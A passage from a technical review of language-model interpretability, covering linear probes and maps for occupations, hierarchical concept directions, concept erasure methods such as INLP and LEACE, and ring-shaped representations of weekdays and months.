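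The account fits the data poorly within the occupation relation. If anything, the affine map worked less well for people whose occupation ranked well (a correlation of −0.39). Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to confusion between names. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top-ranked words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. A probe trained on the official label would then have to detect "actor" in an activation that mostly describes a rabbi. Politicians with common surnames could cause the same problem, and the error would look like a failure of linearity.

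### What the maps pick out

A successful map for "occupation of a person" may pick out something more general than that relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a personal characteristic were interchangeable, at a faithfulness of around 65%. The occupation-to-gender map even did better on personal characteristics than the map built for them. Maps whose answers were countries formed a similar group.

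Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract properties, such as gender or country, from many kinds of subject. They call these properties coarse-grained because each one serves many relations, not because they are broad categories like "politician". The near-perfect score for the gender associated with an occupation therefore shows how GPT-J encodes a stereotype about a word such as "doctor", but little about how it encodes the category of doctors.

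Christ and colleagues added relations about the gender of named actors, athletes, scientists and authors, expecting them to group with the other gender relations. Instead, the maps for named people formed a separate group. A direction found with occupation words may therefore fail on the names of people who have those occupations, so results for the word "senator" may not apply to the names of actual senators.

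Rohweder and colleagues found related evidence by combining parts of different affine maps. An affine map has a part that depends on the subject and a constant part that is the same for every subject. They combined the subject part of the map for an athlete's sport with the constant from the map for the athlete's playing position. The hybrid gave the correct position for 21 of 24 athletes, compared with 19 for the original position map. The constant therefore seems to determine the kind of answer, while much of the subject part is shared between relations.

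A constant of this kind can make a relation look linear without much knowledge of the subject. Lu and colleagues invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, including occupations and CEOs, and asked four models about them. The more linear the relation, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. One model labelled the invented Busu Bobaka a YouTuber. This is only a correlation across 15 relations, but it suggests that models can produce a plausible occupation for almost any name. A test on occupations should therefore compare a map with the most common answer as well as with random guessing. In one of Christ and colleagues' tests on new subjects, compressed versions of the maps were right 42% of the time on average, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer.

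### Footballers and athletes

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* compares narrow categories with the broad ones that contain them, which none of these relations does. It applies a method called Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE) to locations, organisations, organisms, research topics and people. In the tree of people, Lionel Messi belongs to "soccer player", which belongs to "athlete". The tree has 224 people, 35 occupations and six broad classes. GPT-5 proposed the entries, and the researchers kept those they could find in Wikidata, a public database.

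LHE adapts the Jacobian method to find one direction for each category. For Llama 3.1 8B it works as follows:

1. Record the activation at the end of "Lionel Messi" in layer 12, and the average activation over the words "soccer player" in layer 21 of the same prompt.
2. Average the model's slopes between these two points over eight examples to get an affine map from people to occupations.
3. Invert the map approximately, and use the inverse to carry the activation for "soccer player" back into the space of people's names.
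4. Average the results over that occupation's examples and rescale them to length 1. This gives a direction for "soccer player".
5. For a new person, choose the occupation whose direction has the largest dot product with the person's activation.

A second map, built the same way, links occupations to broad classes. Accuracy is how often the method picks the right category. To test causality, the researchers subtracted the correct category's direction from the activation, added another category's direction, and checked whether the model now gave the new category a higher probability than the old one. The scores for people average the two levels.

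| Model | Accuracy for people | Causality for people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.25 |

These are high accuracies for a method that uses a single direction per category, and the researchers tested it on whole branches of the tree that they had left out when building the maps. For locations, they built the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The direction for a new occupation still comes from that occupation's own name, in prompts that pair it with its members. The test therefore shows that the map from people to occupations carries over to new occupations, but not that a "politician" direction built from legislators could be used to identify a mayor as a politician, which is the harder test described earlier. The results for people don't include a separate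 score for politicians.

A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier trained on labelled activations, did much worse than LHE. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached an accuracy of 0.64 for people and a causality of 0.32, even though its training data included some of the test examples. LHE reached an accuracy of 0.89 and a causality of 0.64 on the same data. Both methods detect a category by projecting the activation onto a direction, so the gap comes from the classifier finding worse directions, not from curvature. If the researchers had trained only the classifier, occupations would have looked less linear than they are.

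Two controls support the results, though both average over all five domains. In the first, the researchers kept the fitted maps but gave every test item a wrong category from the same level. Accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02 in all four models, so LHE does more than distinguish members from categories. The control is less demanding than it sounds, because every shuffled label is wrong and a method that is right 75% of the time can match at most 25% of them. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, who fitted their probes to random labels, the researchers didn't refit LHE, so the control doesn't measure how much the method could memorise.

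The second control replaced each edit to the activation with one of the same length in a random direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, causality fell from 0.56 to 0.001, so the edits' success depends on their direction.

### Readable but hard to change

Qwen3 14B has an accuracy of 0.85 for people but a causality of only 0.25. The researchers conclude only that a probe can read information from a direction even if changing the activation along it has little effect on the output. They do not conclude that the model encodes occupations linearly but uses them non-linearly.

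Low causality often seems to reflect how the edit was made. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B across all five domains, the model's top answer stayed the same in 86% of failed edits. An edit in a wrong direction would more often produce a different wrong answer, so many of these edits may have been too weak.

Measured causality also depends on the prompt. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions. With a plain list of sentences of the form "X is a Y", causality for people on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.64 to 0.92, while accuracy stayed at about 0.88. Since accuracy did not change, the new prompt is very unlikely to have made the encoding of occupations more linear.

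The choice of layers to edit makes an even larger difference. Editing every layer of Llama 3.1 8B gave a causality of 0.56 across the five domains, and editing only layers 1 to 10 gave 0.40. Editing only layers 12 to 21, where the directions were found, gave 0.04. By layer 12, the model may already have copied the information from the name to later positions in the text, where the edit can't reach it. A researcher who edited only those middle layers might wrongly conclude that the directions don't affect the model's answers.

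### Comparing broad and narrow levels

The accuracy for people doesn't show whether broad categories are more linear than narrow ones, because the test of broad categories starts from occupation names, such as "soccer player", instead of people. It therefore doesn't show whether "athlete" can be read directly from Messi's activation. The test also uses fewer than 35 names and only six classes, which makes guessing easier.

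In another experiment in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, the researchers edited the activation at a person's name to replace one occupation with another, then asked the model separately for the person's occupation and broad class. When the new occupation belonged to the same class, as when a soccer player becomes a tennis player, the occupation should change but the class should remain "athlete". When it belonged to a different class, as when a soccer player becomes a physicist, both answers should change. Every edit used only the directions of the two occupations, not those of the broad classes.

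| Model | Same class: occupation changed | Same class: broad class kept | New class: occupation changed | New class: broad class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 44% | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 96% | 4% | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 73% | 70% | 0% | 57% |

Edits across classes usually changed the model's answer about the broad class but almost never its answer about the occupation. For most of these people, the edited model would rate "scientist" above "athlete" while still rating "soccer player" above "physicist". This suggests that the model doesn't infer the broad class from the occupation. The activation for a name may carry information about the class that an edit can change separately.

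That would fit the earlier picture in which subtypes share a component, here one common to all scientists. Adding the "physicist" direction would then be enough to change the class, but the part specific to physicists might be too small to outweigh everything else the model encodes about a famous footballer. On this reading, broad classes are at least as easy to change linearly as the occupations inside them.

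The evidence is thin, though. Each row covers only 25 to 30 people, so one person accounts for three or four percentage points. The two questions also used different examples and different sets of possible answers, which could make the broad answer easier to shift. The pattern isn't specific to LHE, since the support vector machine and a third method, which uses each category's average activation, also produced it. It was weaker for locations. On Llama 3.1 8B, edits intended to move a place to a new region changed its country 32% of the time and its region 55% of the time.

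### How many dimensions do occupations need?

When the researchers inverted the map in step 3, they kept only its strongest components. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy and causality over the five domains were highest with roughly 150 to 250 components, out of 4,096 dimensions. Hernandez and colleagues kept 131 components to edit people's occupations in GPT-J.

LHE assigns one direction to each category, so the directions for 35 occupations can span at most 35 dimensions, however many components are used to calculate them. The best number of components describes how much of the map is useful, not whether occupations fill a flat subspace of 150 dimensions. It tended to be larger where each category had more members, with a correlation of 0.65 for accuracy across 12 pairs of levels, but the correlation for causality was only 0.12.

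On average across domains, edits worked better with a separate map for each domain than with one global map. Maps built on one domain also often failed to produce working edits in another. The researchers infer that each domain has its own subspace. For people, however, the results varied by model. On Llama 3.1 8B, using the global map instead of the separate maps lowered accuracy from 0.89 to 0.53 and causality from 0.64 to 0.39. On Llama 3.2 3B, it made almost no difference, and on Qwen3 14B, the global map did better. It is therefore uncertain whether people have their own subspace.

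The researchers also compared the shapes of the domains with persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records when separate groups merge and when loops appear. The five domains resembled one another more than they resembled random vectors or nouns from ordinary text. But the domain vectors had passed through LHE's maps, while the noun vectors came straight from the model, so some of the similarity may come from the method. The comparison also measures only how alike two shapes are, not whether occupations form clusters, loops or neither.

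### A non-linear decoder for comparison

Among these studies, a supplementary test of LHE comes closest to comparing linear and non-linear probes on occupations. After trying 18 settings, the researchers trained an MLP with 256 hidden neurons on Llama 3.1 8B for each domain and level. The MLPs' accuracy averaged 0.34 across the domains, compared with 0.75 for LHE.

This result is weaker evidence against a non-linear encoding than it seems, because LHE had much more information to work with than the MLP. LHE takes its map from the slopes of the trained model, so each example provides a table of information about how the model links a person to an occupation. The MLP had to learn the link from pairs of activations, with only about 200 people in total, and then apply it to branches of the tree that weren't in its training data. It probably failed for lack of data. LHE also beat the ordinary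 linear classifier by a wide margin, and that gap isn't evidence against a linear encoding.

A fair test would train linear and non-linear probes on the same data and compare the gap between their scores for people, occupations and broad classes. The supplementary test has no separate score for people or for each level, so it can't show whether a non-linear probe improves on a linear one more for "athlete" than for "soccer player". The researchers say their results don't imply that models represent hierarchies entirely linearly.

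### Splitting "left" and "right"

*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that "left" and "right", as labels for political opinions, each combine several concepts. Its example is France's National Front, which people usually call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. A single direction trained on such labels would mix positions that do not always go together.

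They therefore split the labels into four dimensions and collected about 10,000 statements on 17 topics.

| Dimension | Left-leaning side | Right-leaning side | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | market | taxes, jobs, banking |
| Diplomatic | globe | nation | immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | liberty | authority | voting rights, guns, free speech |
| Society | progress | tradition | religion, education, culture |

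The confusion between labels also appears in activations. When Hu and colleagues plotted Llama 3 8B's layer 20 activations for the statements in two dimensions, the right-leaning "market" statements overlapped with the left-leaning "liberty" ones. Separate groups can overlap in a two-dimensional plot, so this alone doesn't show that a linear probe would confuse them.

For each dimension, they looked for a direction that separates the two sides, using three methods: the difference between the average activations of left- and right-leaning statements, the main direction of variation among the differences between paired statements, and a linear probe. Across eight open models, these directions could be used to detect the leaning of new statements, including ones unlike the training data. Adding the directions to the models' activations also changed the leaning of the text they generated.

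The remedy is better labels, as in the Othello case, but Hu and colleagues replaced one broad axis with four narrower ones instead of swapping one pair of labels for another. Political leaning would then need a flat subspace of several dimensions instead of a single direction. But all three methods assume a direction for each dimension, so they could not have detected a curve.

The labels also describe what a statement supports, which doesn't identify the speaker's role, since a senator can disagree with another senator and agree with a mayor. A direction for "market" therefore can't be used as a direction for "senator". But the same method could test the earlier suggestion of splitting "politician" into facts such as holding office and belonging to a party, since a retired president, a party organiser and an unelected minister may each have only some of these features.

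## Is everything a model holds about a category inside one linear subspace?

The linear subspace hypothesis is that one linear subspace contains all of a model's information about a concept. This is a stronger claim than that some direction reveals a person's occupation, because the rest of the activation might reveal it too. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner and colleagues give this subspace |C| − 1 dimensions, where |C| is the number of values the concept can take. Singular and plural would need one dimension, and 28 professions would need 27.

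They tested the hypothesis on singular and plural verbs in English, grammatical gender in French and sentiment in restaurant reviews, using versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. They split each activation into the part inside the subspace and the rest, and used the model's own next-word probabilities to measure how much information about the concept each part contains. If the hypothesis held exactly, removing the subspace would remove all of this information, and the subspace alone would keep all of it. On average, removing the subspace removed 64% of the information, and the subspace alone kept 50%.

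Correlations make such figures hard to interpret. If a model used only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%, knowing the verb would be enough to know whether it is singular. The part of the activation that encodes the verb would then carry all 0.88 bits of information about number, even if the model had a separate direction for number. Biographies could pose the same problem if almost everyone whose biography mentions an election is a politician.

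Guerner and colleagues combined the subspace part of one activation with the remainder of another to break such correlations when measuring information. But the correlations could still have affected which subspace their method found, and they couldn't tell whether this or a non-linear encoding explained the shortfall.

A linear subspace can control a model's choices without holding all the information about a category. For English verbs, a one-dimensional subspace kept only 52% to 55% of the information about number. Yet by changing only that part of the activation, the researchers could make the models choose singular or plural almost as reliably as the unedited models chose the correct form.

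### Removing directions until the probe fails

One way to find everything a linear probe can use is to remove it piece by piece. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe and rescale its weights to get a direction *w* of length 1.
2. Remove each activation's projection on that direction: *x′ = x − (x·w)w*.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.

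Removing a category with iterative nullspace projection (INLP) can take many rounds. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) used INLP to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. After 20 rounds, which removed 360 dimensions, a probe still predicted part of speech better than always guessing the most common label.

Part of the problem is that the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction in which the network writes it. In the earlier example, the network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), and the correct probe for "cat" is (1, −1). Removing the probe's direction moves a happy cat to (1.5, 1.5), an unhappy cat to (0.5, 0.5), a happy dog to (1, 1) and an unhappy dog to (0, 0). If the four cases are equally common, a new linear probe can still tell cats from dogs with 75% accuracy.

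A better method is to measure the amount of "cat" with the reading direction and adjust it along the writing direction. Setting the amount to its average, 0.5, puts the happy cat and the happy dog at the same point, (1.5, 1), and both unhappy animals at (0.5, 0). This removes the information about cats without changing "happy".

### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes this adjustment for any number of classes:

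*r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)*

Here *μ* is the average activation, *W* applies the whitening described earlier, *P* keeps only the directions in which the whitened class averages differ, and *W⁺* reverses the whitening. The averages of *k* classes differ in at most *k* − 1 directions, so LEACE removes at most 27 dimensions for 28 professions and, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, at most one for a yes-or-no label. For the 18 parts of speech, it removed 17.

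Belrose and colleagues proved that after LEACE, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score at the class's average activation. LEACE gives every class the same average activation, so the probe's average scores are also the same for every class. Under any convex loss, including the standard one for training classifiers, variation around that average can't lower the average loss. Conversely, if no linear probe beats a constant guess, every class must have the same average activation. Among all affine maps with this guarantee, LEACE changes the activations least.

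The guarantee covers a probe's loss but not every measure of its performance. Suppose all chemists score 0, while three quarters of politicians score −1 and the rest score 3. Both groups average 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 87.5% of people correctly if the groups are equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about how well a linear score ranks pairs of examples.

Non-linear probes can also succeed after LEACE. In the earlier example, regional officials sit at 0 on a line, between local officials at −1 and national ones at 1. If local and national officials are equally common, regional officials and the others both average 0, so LEACE changes nothing. A probe that squares the coordinate identifies regional officials perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) illustrates this using two groups of two points in a plane, which a bent boundary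 can still separate after LEACE.

Finally, the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit LEACE. The class averages of new activations will differ slightly, so a probe may still detect the category.

### Profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues compared several ways of finding a profession subspace in BERT. They turned each short biography into one activation, then used separate sets of biographies to find the subspace, train linear probes and test them. As well as retention and leakage, they measured how the subspace relates to gender:

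- Purity is the error rate of a probe that predicts gender from inside the profession subspace. A high value means the subspace holds little about gender.
- Interference is the error rate of a probe that predicts gender from the rest of the activation. A low value means that removing the subspace leaves gender readable.

| Method of finding the subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
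|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 76.0% | 63.0% | 26.6% | 0.8% |
| Class averages | 72.2% | 29.8% | 0.8% | 14.8% |
| Covariance with labels | 72.0% | 30.0% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Random directions | 53.4% | 74.3% | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| Ideal value | 74.7% | 30.0% | 46.5% | 0.9% |

A linear probe on the full activation identifies the right profession 74.7% of the time, compared with 30.0% for always guessing "professor". The subspaces found by logistic regression and LEACE both retain all the information the full probe can use. Probes on these subspaces score slightly higher than the full probe because probes with fewer inputs generalise better. But a new probe still reaches 63.8% after the logistic regression subspace is removed, whereas it does no better than always guessing "professor"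 after the LEACE subspace is removed.

Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept can have more than one high-retention subspace, because the activation may hold redundant information. A researcher who finds that professions form a tree in one such subspace can't assume they form a tree in another.

However, the cat example shows that leakage doesn't require a second copy of the information. Linear discriminant analysis and LEACE have the same retention and purity because they read the same coordinates of the activation. But linear discriminant analysis removes the reading directions, while LEACE removes the differences between class averages. This difference alone lowers leakage from 63.0% to 30.0%.

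The LEACE result, that 27 of BERT's 768 dimensions contain everything a linear probe can read, gives only limited support to the linear subspace hypothesis because much of it is guaranteed in advance. A linear probe for 28 classes compares only 27 independent differences between scores, so some 27-dimensional subspace always retains what it reads. LEACE also removes all linear information about any 28 labels, even random ones, from the data used to fit it. The experiment does show that, on new biographies, keeping one subspace retained the linear information and removing the same subspace erased it. It can't rule out information that only a non-linear probe could read.

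Profession also overlaps with gender, probably because many professions in the biographies are mostly male or mostly female. Removing LEACE's profession subspace raised the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Removing LEACE's single gender direction raised the error in predicting profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%.

After BERT was fine-tuned on professions, its information about them was much harder to confine to one linear subspace. Random directions retained 84.1%, as much as the full activation, and removing the logistic regression subspace also left leakage at 84.1%. LEACE reduced leakage to 38.0%, still eight points above guessing.

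These results concern which profession a person has, not whether the person belongs to a broader category. None of the 28 professions is a political office, and all 28 appeared in every part of the data, so the results don't test new professions. Naowarat and colleagues did test new values, using HuBERT, a speech model. They fitted LEACE to 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. Leakage was 54.4%, compared with 2.7% for guessing. When they fitted and tested LEACE on the same speakers, leakage fell to 2.7%.

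Fitting 40 dimensions to 1,172 speakers reduced leakage on the new speakers to 39.7%. Increasing the subspace to 700 of the 768 dimensions reduced it to 3.7% but tripled the error rate for identifying speech sounds to 37%. A subspace fitted to a few political offices could likewise miss what distinguishes other offices.

### Why removing one direction doesn't test need

To test whether a model relies on a concept, researchers often remove the probe's direction during a run and measure how much performance falls. Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe* why this can mislead. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, *y*). Performance collapses if later layers use the first coordinate and stays the same if they use the second, but in both cases a new probe can still read *y* perfectly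 from the second coordinate.

Jiang trained small networks to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones (parity), the result of a series of permutations, and the nesting depth of brackets. After Jiang removed one direction, newly fitted probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. For parity and permutations, the removal reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%, which could suggest they didn't need the information.

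Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the networks' 128 dimensions. This eliminated 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of network and task. Removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 4%, so the loss isn't simply due to removing many dimensions.

The directions that INLP removes may also contain other information the task needs. Parity has only two values, so LEACE could hide it from linear probes by removing one direction. In Jiang's example, the two cases differ along (1, 1), so removing that direction would remove both copies. The choice of method can also change the layer at which a concept seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues removed parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

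They also used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of larger language models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on linearly readable part-of-speech information. An older method called SAL raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it removes more of the other information in the activations.

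A researcher who removes a "politician" direction and sees no change in the output should therefore refit a probe at the same layer before concluding that the output doesn't depend on the category. Information that survives the removal might also help explain why the edits described earlier rarely changed the occupations that Qwen3 14B gave.

A network may still encode information in another form when a retrained linear probe fails to find it. In one of Jiang's runs on parity, after the removal of 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, barely above chance, but the network still solved the task. It may have used a non-linear encoding, though a single run is weak evidence.

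### Can a stronger probe recover the concept?

Kernel methods extend erasure to some non-linear probes by expanding each activation into a longer list of features. For an activation with two coordinates, a quadratic kernel corresponds to six features: a constant, the two coordinates, their squares and their product. Removing a direction in this larger space blocks probes that use the same features. A small network then learns to produce vectors in the original activation space that match the edited features.

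Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, applied this method to GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector. Before erasure, probes with any of their kernels, including a linear one, could tell male-biased from female-biased words with over 99% accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a probe with the same kernel and settings averaged 59%, but one with different settings reached 98%. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 97% regardless of the kernel used for erasure.

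Other kinds of probe could therefore still detect gender after one kind was blocked. Before erasure, a linear probe could detect it almost perfectly, so the other probes' success doesn't mean that gender lies mainly along a curve.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aimed to block a much wider range of probes. Their method minimises a measure of the dependence between the activation and the label, computed over many smooth functions of both. With suitable kernels, the measure is zero only if the two are statistically independent. A series of small networks is trained to lower it step by step while preserving other information.

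Obliviator and earlier methods were used to remove gender from BERT's activations for biographies, and each method was scored by the most accurate of ten non-linear probes. Before removal, probe accuracy was 99.4%. Obliviator reduced it to close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. The best earlier method left it 8 percentage points above that baseline, or 14 points for a fine-tuned BERT. In a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Obliviator could remove gender with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession when it had access to the profession labels.

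The same experiments show that a failed probe doesn't prove that the information was erased. After the researchers applied a simpler version of the method, MLP probes performed at chance, but a kernel probe was still right about 80% of the time. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the MLPs did about as well as the kernel probe, which shows that the information was still there and the MLPs hadn't learned to extract it.

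Belrose and colleagues suspect that complete non-linear erasure without other damage is infeasible unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activation could hold a concept in encrypted form. Obliviator's results are encouraging, but testing ten probes can't rule out that another could recover gender. The method also produces new features instead of editing the activations, so it doesn't directly show where the model encoded gender. These experiments erase gender rather than profession, so they don't show how much non-linear information about occupations would remain after LEACE.

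### What leakage can mean

Leakage often reflects a poor estimate of the subspace. To check, a researcher can apply LEACE with the same labels and repeat the linear test on the original data and on new data. If leakage disappears on both, the first method removed the wrong directions. If it disappears only on the original data, the estimate doesn't generalise, and more examples or a wider range of subtypes may help.

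If a model encodes a category redundantly in two subspaces, a new probe trained after one is removed will be about as accurate as before. To learn whether the model uses both copies, a researcher can remove each one separately and then both together, and compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing random subspaces of the same size. If performance drops only when both are removed, either copy alone is probably enough for the model.

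A subspace with too few dimensions is a particular risk for a broad category. In the earlier example, 25 political offices each have their own direction, and the noise level is 0.1. Suppose half the people are politicians, spread evenly across the offices. With only the labels "politician" and "not a politician", LEACE removes one direction. A senator's coordinate on the senator axis falls only from 1 to 0.98, while everyone who isn't a politician has 0.02 on every axis. No linear probe trained in the usual way can now detect politicians, but an MLP that checks each office separately can still detect them almost perfectly.

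The example contains no curved structure, even though this leakage looks non-linear. If the researcher instead labels all 25 offices separately and treats everyone else as a 26th class, LEACE removes 25 dimensions and leaves only noise. Repeating the erasure with detailed labels can therefore show whether a yes-or-no label caused the leakage.

If a non-linear probe still succeeds on new people after this, it is using information that the averages of the labelled offices don't capture. The activations may have a non-linear structure within each office, or the labels may miss important subtypes. The probe may also be using a correlated feature, such as mentions of elections, or memorising examples. A control with random labels can help detect memorisation.

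Testing on another dataset helps separate these explanations. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer compared linear probes with MLPs on identity groups such as ethnicity and gender. The linear probes usually did at least as well, but MLPs trained on Jigsaw, a large set of online comments, did better and kept that advantage on other datasets. MLPs trained on another dataset, SBIC, did worse than linear probes on new data, which suggests that they had learned quirks of SBIC's labels. Even the advantage on Jigsaw might reflect its size, since it had 10 to 20 times as many training examples as SBIC.

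Even complete erasure would not reveal the category's shape. If the 25 offices lay on a ring, LEACE with office labels would remove the plane containing the ring, and the measured leakage would be the same as if the offices were scattered across that plane.

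## When is a concept encoded on a curve, and does the model use the curve?

Erasure can find the directions that carry a category, but finding the category's shape requires other tests. The best-known curve in language models is the ring of weekdays, which researchers have found in several models and used to change a model's answers. More recent experiments have tested whether a model uses such a ring for calendar arithmetic and whether the positions between two days on the ring mean anything.

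### Finding the ring

Engels and colleagues found the ring with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from as few of them as possible. Two directions are enough to span the ring's plane, but almost every point on the ring would need both, and training penalises each active direction. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many directions, each pointing at a different part of the ring. Neighbouring directions are similar, so a group of similar directions may be parts of one larger feature.

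The researchers sorted the dictionaries of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B into such groups, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both models, one group placed the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and another did the same for months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the 20th century.

To search for such groups automatically, Engels and colleagues turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two scores:

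*S = min I(a; b)*

*M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε × typical size of v·f + c)*

The first score, *S*, is the smallest mutual information *I* between the feature's two coordinates, *a* and *b*, under any rotation. It is near zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. On a ring it stays high, because knowing cos θ leaves only two possible values for sin θ.

The second score, *M*, is the largest share of points *f* that fit in a narrow band, whose position depends on *v* and *c*. Suppose all seven days are equally common and *ε* is 0.1. If each day had its own direction, a band around zero on Monday's direction would hold the other six days, so *M* would be 86%. If the days were evenly spaced on a ring, no band could hold more than two days, so *M* would be 29%. A low *M* and a high *S* suggest a feature that does not split into simpler parts.

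Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th on a combination of the two scores. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable groups. Models may have few such features, or the features may need more than two dimensions.

### Moving the day around the ring

Engels and colleagues then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both rings but answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a ring without being able to do the arithmetic.

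For the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the activation at the day's name onto a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point on that circle and replaced its components outside the circle's plane with their average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation, so the plane's two coordinates contained nearly all the information about the day that the later layers used.

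The plane the autoencoder found also worked, and it carried over better between layers. When the researchers applied both layer 8 planes to layer 6 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane still switched the answer, while the one fitted to the prompts had almost no effect.

This is good evidence that the models use the plane, but the test could give the same result for any seven well-separated points in a plane. A model might use each day's position even if the points between Monday and Tuesday had no meaning. Engels and colleagues looked for continuity using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late phrases closer to the next.

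### Where curves come from

A curve can arise from simple statistics about which words occur together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) started from the same co-occurrence table that Nava and Wyart used for hierarchies. They assumed translation symmetry, which means that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them. March and April, for example, have the same entry as September and October.

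They proved that the principal components of the word vectors are then waves. If the entries also fall exponentially with time, the vector for a month at position *x* in the year, with *x* running from −1 to 1, is proportional to

*[a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …]*, where *aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))*

and *σ* sets how slowly the entries fall. The first two coordinates trace a circle once a year. The later ones oscillate faster but are weaker, so they add ripples to the circle. Historical years do not wrap around, and for them the theory gives an open curve instead.

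An example with invented numbers shows how the order of the words determines the shape. Four words have vectors of length 1, and the entries below are their dot products with one another. Subtracting the average vector leaves three components.

| Arrangement | Entries between different words | Strengths of the components | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, such as the four seasons | 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for opposites | 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | mainly a square, so four points on a circle |
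| Line, such as four ranks | 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for one, two and three steps | 1.00, 0.56, 0.38 | a U in the first two components |
| No order | 0.4 for every pair | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | a regular tetrahedron |

When the words have no order, no pair of components is much stronger than the rest, and the words' representations form a simplex like those that Park and colleagues describe. An order strengthens the first components and makes the representations lie along a loop or a U-shaped curve.

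The predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model. The circle of months also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, because many other words depend on the season. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

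The theory explains why a ring appears in GPT-2, which can't use it for arithmetic. If the statistics of text are enough to produce the shape, we can learn little about what the model does with the shape just by finding it.

Modell and colleagues gave a more general account of when distances on a curve match distances between the values it represents. They assume that nearby values have representations with a high cosine similarity, which falls as the values move apart. Suppose the similarity of two values a small distance *d* apart is about 1 − *cd*². Their representations have length 1, so the distance between them is

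*√(2 − 2(1 − cd²)) = √(2c) · d*

Adding up many small steps gives a path whose length is proportional to the distance between the two values. Modell and colleagues proved that the shortest path on the manifold is then as long as the shortest path between the values, up to a choice of unit, even if the exact formula for the similarity is unknown. On a ring of days, the path from Monday to Wednesday should be twice as long as the path from Monday to Tuesday.

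The exponential formula for months does not quite meet this condition, because similarity falls in proportion to *d* instead of *d*² for small *d*. Each step has a length proportional to √*d*, so halving *d* makes the whole path √2 times longer, and the curve has no finite length. We can't tell which description is right from the average activations of twelve months, because they don't include any points between the months.

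### Steering along a curve

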